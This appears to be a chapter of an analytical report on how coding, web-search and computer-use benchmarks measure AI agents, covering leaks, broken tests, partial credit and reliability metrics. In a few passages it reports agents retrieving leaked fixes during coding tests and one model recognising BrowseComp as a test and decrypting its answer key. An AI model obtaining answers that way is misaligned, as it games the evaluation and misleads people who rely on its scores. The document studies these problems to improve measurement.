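GPT-5.2 got a hint about the Django login problem and wrote out the two missing lines. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, but the model put the lines before the check for other kinds of login, which locks people out. It had warned that its patch was approximate. A leaked answer can evidently help a lot without being enough to pass, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points leaks added to any model's score.

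An agent can also find the answer during the test, either on the web or in the project's history if the tester left that on the disk. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment that Cursor, which sells a code editor and has its own coding model, ran on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

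Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of the model's successes, or about 55 of its original 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points in the second run, when it could no longer access the answers. If it still solved everything it had solved unaided before, it also solved about three quarters of the "copied" tasks once it had to work them out. Readers who see only the 63% could wrongly conclude that the model could do only about a third of what it got credit for.

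If an agent passes a coding test by finding an existing fix, the test has measured search, and its result belongs under that item on the checklist, even though a programmer who did the same would have done her job well. Benchmarks handle this differently. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark lets agents use the internet but gives zero to any run that consults a source containing the solution. Terminal-Bench's developers simply tell agents not to look up solutions, and report that this is "surprisingly effective".

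### How bad tests move a score both ways

SWE-bench Pro was supposed to be longer and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. As in Verified, many of the faults made good work fail, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were misleading or omitted a requirement. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. *SWE-Bench Pro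 is even worse* gives a lower figure than 30% for *SWE-bench Pro*. It audits the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which would leave out tasks that are too easy to pass.

So is the rise from 23% to 80% real? Suppose a share *b* of the tasks is broken and an agent scores *s* overall. At one extreme the agent passed every broken task, and its score on the sound ones is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). At the other it failed them all, and its score on the sound ones is *s* / (1 − *b*), up to a maximum of 100%. With 30% of the tasks broken:

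- An overall score of 23.3% means somewhere between 0% and 33% on the sound tasks.
- An overall score of 80.3% means somewhere between 72% and 100%.

The ranges don't overlap, so bad tests cannot explain the rise, although leaks could still explain part of it. The bad tests do make small differences between scores unreliable. Two agents that score 75% and 80% could easily rank in the opposite order on the sound tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

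A model's score can also vary on the same benchmark. Morph, which tracks these results, lists a developer-reported score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, 18 points below what Cursor got before it blocked access to the answers. In September 2026, the best score Morph found on a single standard scaffold was 61.5%, while the best developer-reported score was 89.9%. Those two scores belong to different models, so the scaffold doesn't explain the whole difference.

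### Where the newer tests stand

Terminal-Bench is probably the closest match to coding as the checklist defines it. The agent works at a command line and has to deliver a finished product, such as a repaired program, a database, a mathematical proof or a musical score. Separate software then inspects it.

Terminal-Bench has gone through five main versions since May 2025, and its scores are meaningless without the version number. Terminal-Bench reports 83.8% for Claude Fable 5 on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, which came out in July 2026 with harder tasks. On version 4.0, a month later, the same model with the same scaffold scored 44.5%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Version 4.0 gave every task an eight-hour limit, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every recent model could solve.

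Earlier repairs had a similar effect. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 12.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes one faulty task that required a query in one database language but tested for another.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and progress on it has been fast. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 64.8% in Snorkel AI's table, 20 points more than Fable 5, released in June. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel's margins of error are about three points. If Artificial Analysis' margins are similar, the order of the top three means little. Version 4.1 has the same tasks with revised scoring. The older version 2.1 is close to saturation. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench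 2.1* listed Opus 5.5 at 87.64% when it was archived in October.

SWE-AGI tests whether models can write whole programs from published standards, such as the definition of the ZIP file format. Zhang and colleagues require the programs to be written in MoonBit, because the language is so new that models have seen little of it and can find few programs to copy. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Both completed all six easy tasks, and most of the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex failed were hard ones.

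Those are impressive results for work that would take an experienced developer weeks or months, but the evaluation was easier than most real projects in two ways. The agents could see a tenth of the tests and resubmit until the hidden ones passed. They also worked from standards that experts had written to remove ambiguity, whereas a real customer may ask only for "something to track our deliveries".

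Scores on long tasks depend heavily on whether the tester gives full or partial credit. Kimi K2.5 passed 92.0% of the individual tests on SWE-AGI's easy tasks but completed only two of the six programs. Google's Android Bench, which has agents build and convert phone apps, shows the same gap with a newer model. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 82.3% of the average task and passed 24.0% of the tasks outright, according to IT之家's *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. The top score in that report was 28.7%. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but an app that is 82% complete may not be usable.

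An even longer test, FrontierSWE, gives agents up to 20 hours for each of 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, its headline number is an average of scores that range from 0 to 100%. A result of 70% therefore does not mean that an agent completed 70% of the tasks.

### Code that people accept and use

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes go in, may reject code even if it passes its tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked the maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write tasks and define what they would accept. Grading includes running tests and checking that the patch leaves unrelated files alone, follows the project's conventions, and comes with useful tests of its own. A patch scores zero if it breaks any rule that the maintainer considers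 essential.

In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output on the screen is the same as if every line had used the function, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of that warning will go there, so a maintainer would reasonably send the patch back.

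Opus 4.8 had the best scores when the benchmark came out in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent, and its claim that the benchmark has 81% fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro is based on its own analysis. It has since replaced the benchmark with version 2.0. But scores are also low on Senior SWE-bench, another test of senior-level work that takes quality into account, where Opus 5.5 scored 39.3% in Snorkel AI's October listing. A model can thus score near the maximum on fixing bugs but much lower on fixing them as an experienced colleague would.

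Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more software that people use. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) measured pull requests, which are proposed code changes, at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases and downloads aren't clean tests of coding ability, because a well-made program may have no audience, and people still have to review and release what agents write. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat lines of code or pull requests as a pass mark.

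A small private test can be more informative for a particular employer than any of these leaderboards. The news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a program of about 8,400 lines it uses to process survey responses, then gave four models three attempts at each. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts, for about $89, and Opus 5.5 in nine, for $29. All four models fixed the simplest bug every time, but none fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other.

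VentureBeat had just created the bugs, so the answers could not have leaked. But the test is too small to rank the models. Ten successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 42% to 85%, and even that range depends on treating three attempts at the same bug as independent.

### Marking the item

Besides the scaffold and a pass mark set in advance, the entry for coding needs the size of the work, the benchmark and its version, and whether partial credit counts. If the mark is "human level", it also needs a score from human developers working under the same conditions. Then:

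- Mark the item passed if an outside tester finds that the agent reaches the mark on complete tasks whose answers it could not have seen or looked up, and experienced developers would accept most of a sample of its passing work.
- Mark it half-passed if the agent reaches the mark on sound automatic tests, but nobody has reviewed the work or the reviewers would send much of it back.
- Mark it unmeasured if the only scores come from the developer or from public tasks with public answers, or if the known faults are large enough to move the score across the mark.

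An agent that reaches none of these has not passed yet. SWE-bench Pro illustrates the last condition. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% could mean anything from 72% to 100% on the sound tasks. That range includes a pass mark of 75%, so with that mark the item is unmeasured. With a pass mark of 70%, the broken tests would not matter, but the list-maker would still have to rule out leaks.

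On the evidence up to November 2026, repairing existing programs deserves a half-pass. The best agents' repairs satisfy most automatic tests, but satisfy a demanding maintainer much less often. Building a whole program from a precise standard also gets a half-pass, based on SWE-AGI, if the pass mark allows repeated submissions. Building one from a customer's vague request remains unmeasured. For everyday office scripts, the best evidence would come from a private test like VentureBeat's, but with more tasks, and with files from the office where the agent will work.

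## Testing the search ability

A scoring program can run an agent's code to find out whether it works, but it can't check a search result that way. To grade search automatically, a tester needs questions with one short answer that somebody already knows. Few of the searches people do at work have such an answer. The office manager comparing phone plans needs a fair summary of several suppliers' offers, and there is no answer key for that.

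Her search has at least six steps, and a correct short answer is good evidence for only some of them:

| Step | In the phone-plan job | Does a correct short answer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a query | Asking for business plans with free roaming, not "best phone plan" | Mostly, because bad queries rarely lead to hard answers |
| Following leads | Noticing that a price list mentions a set-up fee, and opening the contract | Mostly, for the same reason |
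| Judging sources | Trusting the contract over a comparison site that suppliers pay | Only if the worse source gives a different answer |
| Reconciling conflicts | Working out that two prices differ because one leaves out tax | Only if the question involves a conflict |
| Knowing when to stop | Deciding that a ninth supplier is unlikely to be cheaper | Partly, if the test limits time or cost |
| Reporting uncertainty | Telling her boss that one exit fee is a guess | No, unless the agent has to state its confidence |

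When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it said that the product could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey how sure it was. Later products may be better at both, but a score on short-answer questions can't show whether they are.

Stopping at the right time is hard for agents. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents keep working on search and other tasks until they had used up a set budget. Larger budgets usually helped at first, but then scores levelled off or fell, partly because the agents lost track of correct answers they had already found.

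### BrowseComp

Jason Wei and colleagues published BrowseComp, the usual benchmark for search, in April 2025. Two of them, Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun, also led the research for the product deep research. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which examines what such tests measure, reports that BrowseComp has 1,266 questions and that its writers worked backwards from the answers.

Suppose a question writer starts from an answer, a small clock museum, and collects facts about it. She then asks which museum opened in the 1970s, occupies a former school, was founded by a retired sailor, and closed for a year after a flood. If there are 5,000 small museums and each clue fits one in twenty, then on average about 250 museums fit the first clue, 12 or 13 fit the first two, and fewer than one fits the first three. Someone starting from the question may have to look into hundreds of museums, but anyone who has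 the name can check the four facts in a few minutes.

The weakness of working backwards is that the writer knows her museum fits the clues but hasn't checked the other 4,999. With only three clues, there would be nearly an even chance that another museum fitted too. The fourth clue reduces that chance to about 3%.

Scores have risen quickly. Deep research scored about 51.5% in 2025. The table accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. Teams of agents score slightly higher. Steel.dev's leaderboard, which consists mostly of developers' own figures, lists four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working in parallel at 92.2% and a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 at 93.3%. All these systems are older than the flagships in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

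BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 91% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The order of the leading systems therefore means little, and the benchmark is close to saturation. Outsiders do seem able to reproduce the high scores. OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models, ran its own test of Opus 5 in August and got 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%.

The scaffold still affects scores a lot. According to Steel.dev's notes, Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 69.0% when the scaffold condensed the earlier part of a long search and 78.6% when the scaffold discarded it.

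BrowseComp controls difficulty and makes answers easy to grade, but it tests only one kind of search, which *COCOABENCH* (2026) describes as searching, proposing candidates and verifying them. The phone-plan job requires breadth instead, and the office manager can't tell from any single fact that she has finished.

### How much of the score is memory

A model may know about the clock museum from its training and use the web only to confirm the name. To find out how often this happens, *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models released by spring 2026 without tools. The best, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions, though a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right.

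Suppose a model answers a share *c* of the questions from memory and a share *s* with tools, and never loses a remembered answer by searching. On the questions it actually had to search for, its score is (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For two of the models, again allowing four attempts:

- MiniMax M2.5 went from 44.5% without tools to 73.0% with them, which gives 51%.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%, which gives 62%.

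MiniMax has the higher total, but DeepSeek looks like the better searcher.

A more direct solution is to ask about things that happened after the model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each based on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp in the same scaffold. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 14 to 36.

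The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. Paid searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the new ones and 30% of BrowseComp's. So the best agent did better than the people even with almost no help from memory. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the people, though, because the writers dropped any question that one of three people could solve within half an hour but didn't screen the questions against the models in the same way.

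*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that agents averaged 6.2% when they could search but the collection no longer held any document supporting the right answer. The same models averaged 26.1% without search. The paper concludes that the agents were mostly searching to confirm their own guesses, and that failed searches led them away from correct ones. But an agent that drops a guess because it can't find support is arguably being careful, and a short-answer test counts that as a wrong answer.

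The paper also reports that when agents did retrieve a supporting document, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, which is harder to excuse.

### GAIA and fixed collections

GAIA's questions also have short answers, but finding them can require reading files and images, calculating and using other tools as well as searching. In February 2025, deep research scored 74.3% on the easiest of the benchmark's three levels and 47.6% on the hardest.

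That mixture is closer to office work than BrowseComp is, but it makes a GAIA score a poor measure of search alone. Here too, models can answer some questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without tools, and each answered at least a fifth of GAIA's questions when given four attempts. To isolate the effect of search, a tester should run GAIA with and without search and report both scores.

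Neither benchmark controls the web. Pages change, and search companies change how they rank them, so two runs a month apart are not quite the same test. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection. It includes documents that people have verified as supporting the answers, along with decoys that look relevant. *CORE* (2026) reports that *BrowseComp-Plus* has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

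Since every agent searches the same documents, researchers can detect small effects. *CAFE* (2026) reports that extra training raised a small model's score from 4.4% to 7.7%, and changes to the web can't explain that gain. The missing-evidence experiment also needed a fixed collection, because nobody can remove every supporting page from the internet.

Searching a curated collection is less realistic than searching the web. Finding the right page among 100,000 is much easier, and the collection is a weak test of whether an agent can avoid junk. A newer version described in *CORE* addresses the first problem with about 553 million documents. A model could still remember the answers in either version, since the questions come from BrowseComp.

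### Leaks and lucky guesses

Search tests leak in the same way as coding tests, and an agent can find the leaked answers through the searching it is supposed to do. OpenAI found GAIA's answers widely available online and blocked several sites before testing deep research. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that recognised BrowseComp as a test and obtained its answers.

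The leaks that developers have caught changed the scores very little and are a much smaller problem than remembered answers. Anthropic rechecked a multi-agent run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with better detection and flagged 11 answers. When it reran those questions with the leaks blocked, the model still got five right, and the overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Lucky guesses are harder to detect, because the grader receives only the museum's name. If an agent narrows 30% of the questions down to three candidates each and then picks at random, it gains about ten percentage points by luck. It may also name the right museum by relying on a travel blog that copied the facts from somewhere else. To catch either problem, someone has to open the pages the agent used.

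### Grading reports

A long report can show which sources the agent trusted, how it dealt with conflicts and where it admitted doubt, all of which a short answer hides. But it is hard to get readers to agree on how good a report is. The best evidence comes from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, in which experts compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced them. *COCOABENCH* reports that the experts agree 70.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

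Averaging over many reports evens out random disagreement, but not a taste that the graders share, such as a liking for length or polish.

Strict scoring helps when testing search. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which the model has to find the relevant facts across several documents and meet every requirement in a detailed brief. A model that makes a material factual error, such as inventing a citation, scores zero on the main measure. This rule seems right for research reports too, because a reader who finds one invented source has to check all the others.

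Such a rule guards against confidently made-up claims, but it doesn't show what the agent failed to find. A report on phone plans can be accurate in every line and still leave out the cheapest provider, and the grader won't notice unless she has done the search herself.

### From finding answers to producing knowledge

OpenAI argued that search was progress toward general AI because "the ability to synthesize knowledge is a prerequisite for creating new knowledge," and concluded that deep research was a significant step toward AGI.

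The first sentence is plausible. A chemist who doesn't know what others have tried may spend years repeating it. Some discoveries may consist largely of combining published findings. For example, one paper might report that a drug lowers a certain hormone, and another that the hormone makes a disease worse, without anyone having read both.

An obvious objection is that looking up a known answer is a different job from research. Whoever wrote each BrowseComp question already knew the answer and chose it because it was easy to check. A researcher has to pick a question worth asking, think of something that isn't on any web page, and find out whether it is true. A prerequisite can also be a small part of the whole. Spelling is more or less a prerequisite for writing a novel, but winning a spelling prize doesn't suggest that someone will soon write one.

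OpenAI's figures from September 2026 mostly support the objection. Astra and Opus 5 are less than a point apart on BrowseComp, but on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks, Astra scored 64.6% and Opus 5 scored 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, with nearly the same search score, scored 22.4% on the scientific tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. This result is new knowledge, yet Astra's search score was only 1.1 points above its predecessor's.

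None of this refutes the first sentence. All three models could already search well, and their scores were too close to the test's ceiling to show much improvement. The sentence is also about synthesis, which BrowseComp barely tests and which a model might manage from memory without searching. The inference to "significant step" is the weak part. Search probably belongs on the list of what a general AI needs, but a high score is a poor guide to which systems can do original research, and a low score would be more informative.

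### Marking the item

Public scores can't settle this item, because the questions are old and nobody has checked the sources behind the answers. A tester can do better with a fairly small private test:

1. Write at least 100 questions that depend on obscure facts from the last three months. Ask them with search switched off, and drop any that the agent gets right.
2. Add some questions that have no findable answer. The agent passes these only by admitting that it doesn't know.
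3. Run the whole set with search on, twice, a few weeks apart. Record the scaffold, the search provider, the budget and the dates.
4. Open the pages behind each correct answer, and give credit only if they support it.
5. Ask for ten reports on real questions from the office, including some on which sources conflict. Have two people grade each one, and give zero for an invented source.

As with coding, setting the pass mark at "human level" requires scores from people working under the same conditions. A test of a hundred questions has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, so an agent that only just reaches the mark needs a longer test.

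The agent passes if it reaches the mark on both the questions and the reports, and half-passes if it does so only on the questions. If the only evidence is a score on an old public test, the item counts as unmeasured.

As of November 2026, finding obscure facts deserves a half-pass at human level. Eight of the 11 models did better than the paid searchers on *LiveBrowseComp*'s new questions, and almost none of their correct answers can have come from memory, although the screening of the questions favoured the models. Writing research reports and searching a firm's own files are both unmeasured. The nearest figure for searching files comes from OpenAI, which says, according to IBTimes UK, that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. An office that relied on it would still have to check its answers.

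## Testing the ability to act in software environments

Executing a task, unlike searching, changes the system the agent is using. If an agent orders the wrong sixty phones from a supplier's website, for example, they will still be delivered. Tests of execution therefore mainly check the state of the system after the agent has finished. The tester sets up a working copy of some software, gives the agent a task, and uses a program to compare the resulting records with the correct ones.

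That comparison can miss that the agent made a harmful change along with the right one, or that it couldn't do the same job again.

### How an agent operates a computer

When an agent works on a screen, each round of its loop starts with a screenshot or a text outline that numbers every button, link and field. Many scaffolds send the model both. On the checkout page for the phone plans, the model might reply by typing "60" into field 14 or clicking button 22. The scaffold carries out the action, waits for the page to respond, and captures it again.

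The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) allowed 500 rounds, with a three-second pause after every action.

The agent always acts on a page that is slightly out of date. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a travel site. The agent correctly decides to click the close button, but misses because the button has moved by the time it clicks.

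### Why this lagged behind coding

In 2025, AI models earned gold-medal scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems but completed only 30–60% of the mostly simple tasks in computer-use benchmarks. In *Computer Use*, Yu Su (2025) calls this a modern version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well at checkers and intelligence tests than to make them perceive and move like a one-year-old.

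Su, who works on these agents at Ohio State University, attributes their difficulties more to the environment than to the clicking. Mathematics and code are formal systems with fixed rules. Websites also have rules, but they differ from site to site and are only partly visible on the screen. GitHub's "issues" are roughly Jira's "tickets" and Trello's "cards". Some shops require an account before the buyer can enter an address, while others take the payment first. People also know things that nobody has written down for the agent, such as which groceries they buy the cheap version of, or whose approval a purchase really needs.

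The comparison with Moravec's paradox is a bit loose. The paradox is usually explained by the fact that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, which isn't true of the ability to use expense portals. Su's point about hidden rules doesn't depend on the paradox, though, and it fits what happened next.

Desktop agents have mostly caught up with coding agents on short tasks. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, the same model completed 20.6%. Coding agents were already doing much longer work by then, such as building the whole programs in SWE-AGI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the coding agents could resubmit until the tests passed and an agent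 filing an expense claim can't, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Tasks that people find easy can still be hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were easy for the five models tested, and 44.4% were hard. Su estimates that many unattended uses need a success rate of about 95%, and none of these scores is close.

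### Websites: WebArena and WebArena-Pro

WebArena, from 2023, runs its own copies of six web applications, so changes to live websites don't affect it. However, its 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, and changes an agent makes in one task can carry over into the next.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) fixed both problems in November. It has 300 separately written tasks on 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Dropbox and Airbnb, and it resets the software before every task. In one task, the agent has to learn from a chat history that a client meeting has moved, and record the new day in a new file. The agent passes only if it opened the chat, it typed the right file name, the file exists, and the file gives the right day.

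The best score is 62.3%, shared by GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 60.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. With 300 tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 points, so these three are too close to rank. Scores fall when a task spans several applications. For example, Codex completed 67.2% of the tasks on a single site and 52.1% of those that crossed sites.

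The benchmark is harder than a random sample of office chores would be, because Kerboua and colleagues tried each candidate task on an AI agent and discarded any that the agent solved at the first attempt. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.0% in OpenCode and 30.3% in a simpler browsing scaffold that let it watch and listen to media directly.

All the top scores came from scaffolds built for coding, which makes it hard to count coding and execution separately in a checklist. The two also overlap in desktop tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files rather than clicking. In one task, it was supposed to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, but it failed at execution because its script edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

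### The desktop: OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. In XLANG Lab's main example, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, matches receipts in an inbox to bank charges, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Two of the records also conflict, and the agent can resolve this only by asking the user, who is played by another model.

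Agents could nearly always click correctly, but they lost track of requirements, ignored messages that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. No model spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing its own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

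Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and finished about one job in five, so each finished job cost roughly $350, which is more than many people would charge for 1.6 hours of office work.

### Full credit and partial credit

Jobs in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average. Partial credit is the average share of the available points an agent earns. Full credit counts only the jobs where the agent earns every point.

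| System | Date | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | August 2026 | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 72.6% |

The Qwen figures are the developer's own, from *Qwen-CUA* (2026). Opus 4.8's 20.6% is the share of jobs it finished, while Astra's 72.6% includes credit for partly finished jobs, so the two figures don't show that agents became more than three times as good in three months. The closest to a fair comparison is 54.8% with 72.6%, which is still a large gain.

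Full credit is much harder to earn than partial credit. If an agent gets each part of a ten-part job right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its partial credit averages 90%. The same agent earns full credit only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), because all ten parts must succeed.

We can't run this calculation backwards to turn Astra's partial score into a full one, because real failures aren't independent. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 equal checkpoints with an independent chance of 54.8%, it would have finished fewer than one job in ten million, but it finished a fifth of them. It evidently got some jobs entirely right and went badly wrong on others, and its average score on the jobs it didn't finish was about 43%. Astra's partial score of 72.6% means only that it finished at most 72.6% of the jobs, and it may have finished far fewer.

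Even two partial scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on an offline subset of 82 jobs from the benchmark's August release, whereas Opus 4.8 was tested on all 108 jobs from the June release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that could run commands directly as well as click, but most of the official baselines could not run commands directly. Each score should be listed with its benchmark release, set of jobs and scaffold.

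Counting only fully correct tasks is the better choice for a pass mark here too, because an accounts department will return an expense claim with one wrong code, and a person who takes over a half-finished job first has to find out which parts are correct.

### Customer service: tau-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually written tau-bench, tests agents that work through a programming interface and never see a screen. A model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has to handle the customer's requests while following the company's written policy.

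In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its messages contain both amounts and the only change to the shop's database is the return of the bottle. It can word the messages however it likes.

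The best model in the paper's own tests, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. There have been several successors:

- In tau2-bench, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, the customer can act on the system too, as when a phone company talks someone through changing a setting. It adds 114 telecom tasks.
- According to *CAST* (2026), tau-trait varies the customers' personalities and has 218 tasks in four industries, including telehealth.
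- Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, have the agent build a customer-service agent for a client and then test what it built. The agents hardly spoke to the client and tended to deliver the first design that ran.

### Succeeding every time

A shop may get the same request thousands of times, so Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all *k* of *k* attempts, averaged over all tasks. To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for each task is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, or C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is about 54%.

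Coding benchmarks often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries and a 1.7% chance of succeeding in all eight. The first number is relevant if somebody can check the attempts and keep the good one, but an agent that issues refunds gets only one try at each.

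Average success is a poor guide to pass^k because pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on each of the others has an average of 80%. It will succeed eight times in a row on all of the first half and about 1.7% of the second, so its pass^8 is about 51%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

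GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, the figure would have been 2%, so it must have been able to do a fair number of tasks dependably. An employer could benefit from this if they knew which tasks those were.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on tau-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA. Their overall reliability score combines how consistent an agent is between runs, how well it copes with faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Accuracy rose a lot in newer models, but reliability improved only moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing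 out, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do a task.

After each task, each agent also reported how confident it was that it had succeeded. On tau-bench, recent models have become better at reporting higher confidence when they succeed than when they fail, which would help people decide which results to check. There was no clear improvement on GAIA.

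Findings about reliability depend partly on how it is defined. For consistency of results, each task is scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, so an agent that always fails gets the same full marks as one that always succeeds. That is reasonable if the aim is to separate reliability from ability, but the score is of little use to an employer without the success rate.

Kerboua and colleagues say that repeated runs would strengthen their conclusions too. Without those runs, WebArena-Pro's 62.3% could come from an agent that reliably completes about 62% of the tasks or from one that has about a 62% chance of completing each task.

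### When doing nothing earns credit

Some of tau-bench's customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database as it was. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, noticed that doing nothing has the same result. They tested an agent that returned empty replies, and it passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, which was higher than GPT-4o's airline score.

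The tasks are sensible, since an airline needs an agent that can refuse requests, but the scoring doesn't check that the agent read the rules or told the customer anything. Zhu and colleagues found a similar loophole in WebArena, where a model grading the answers accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer. This and other scoring faults inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

Faults in a test can also make agents look worse than they are. In the original OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had stopped working because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because an audit they cite had found errors in the other 24.

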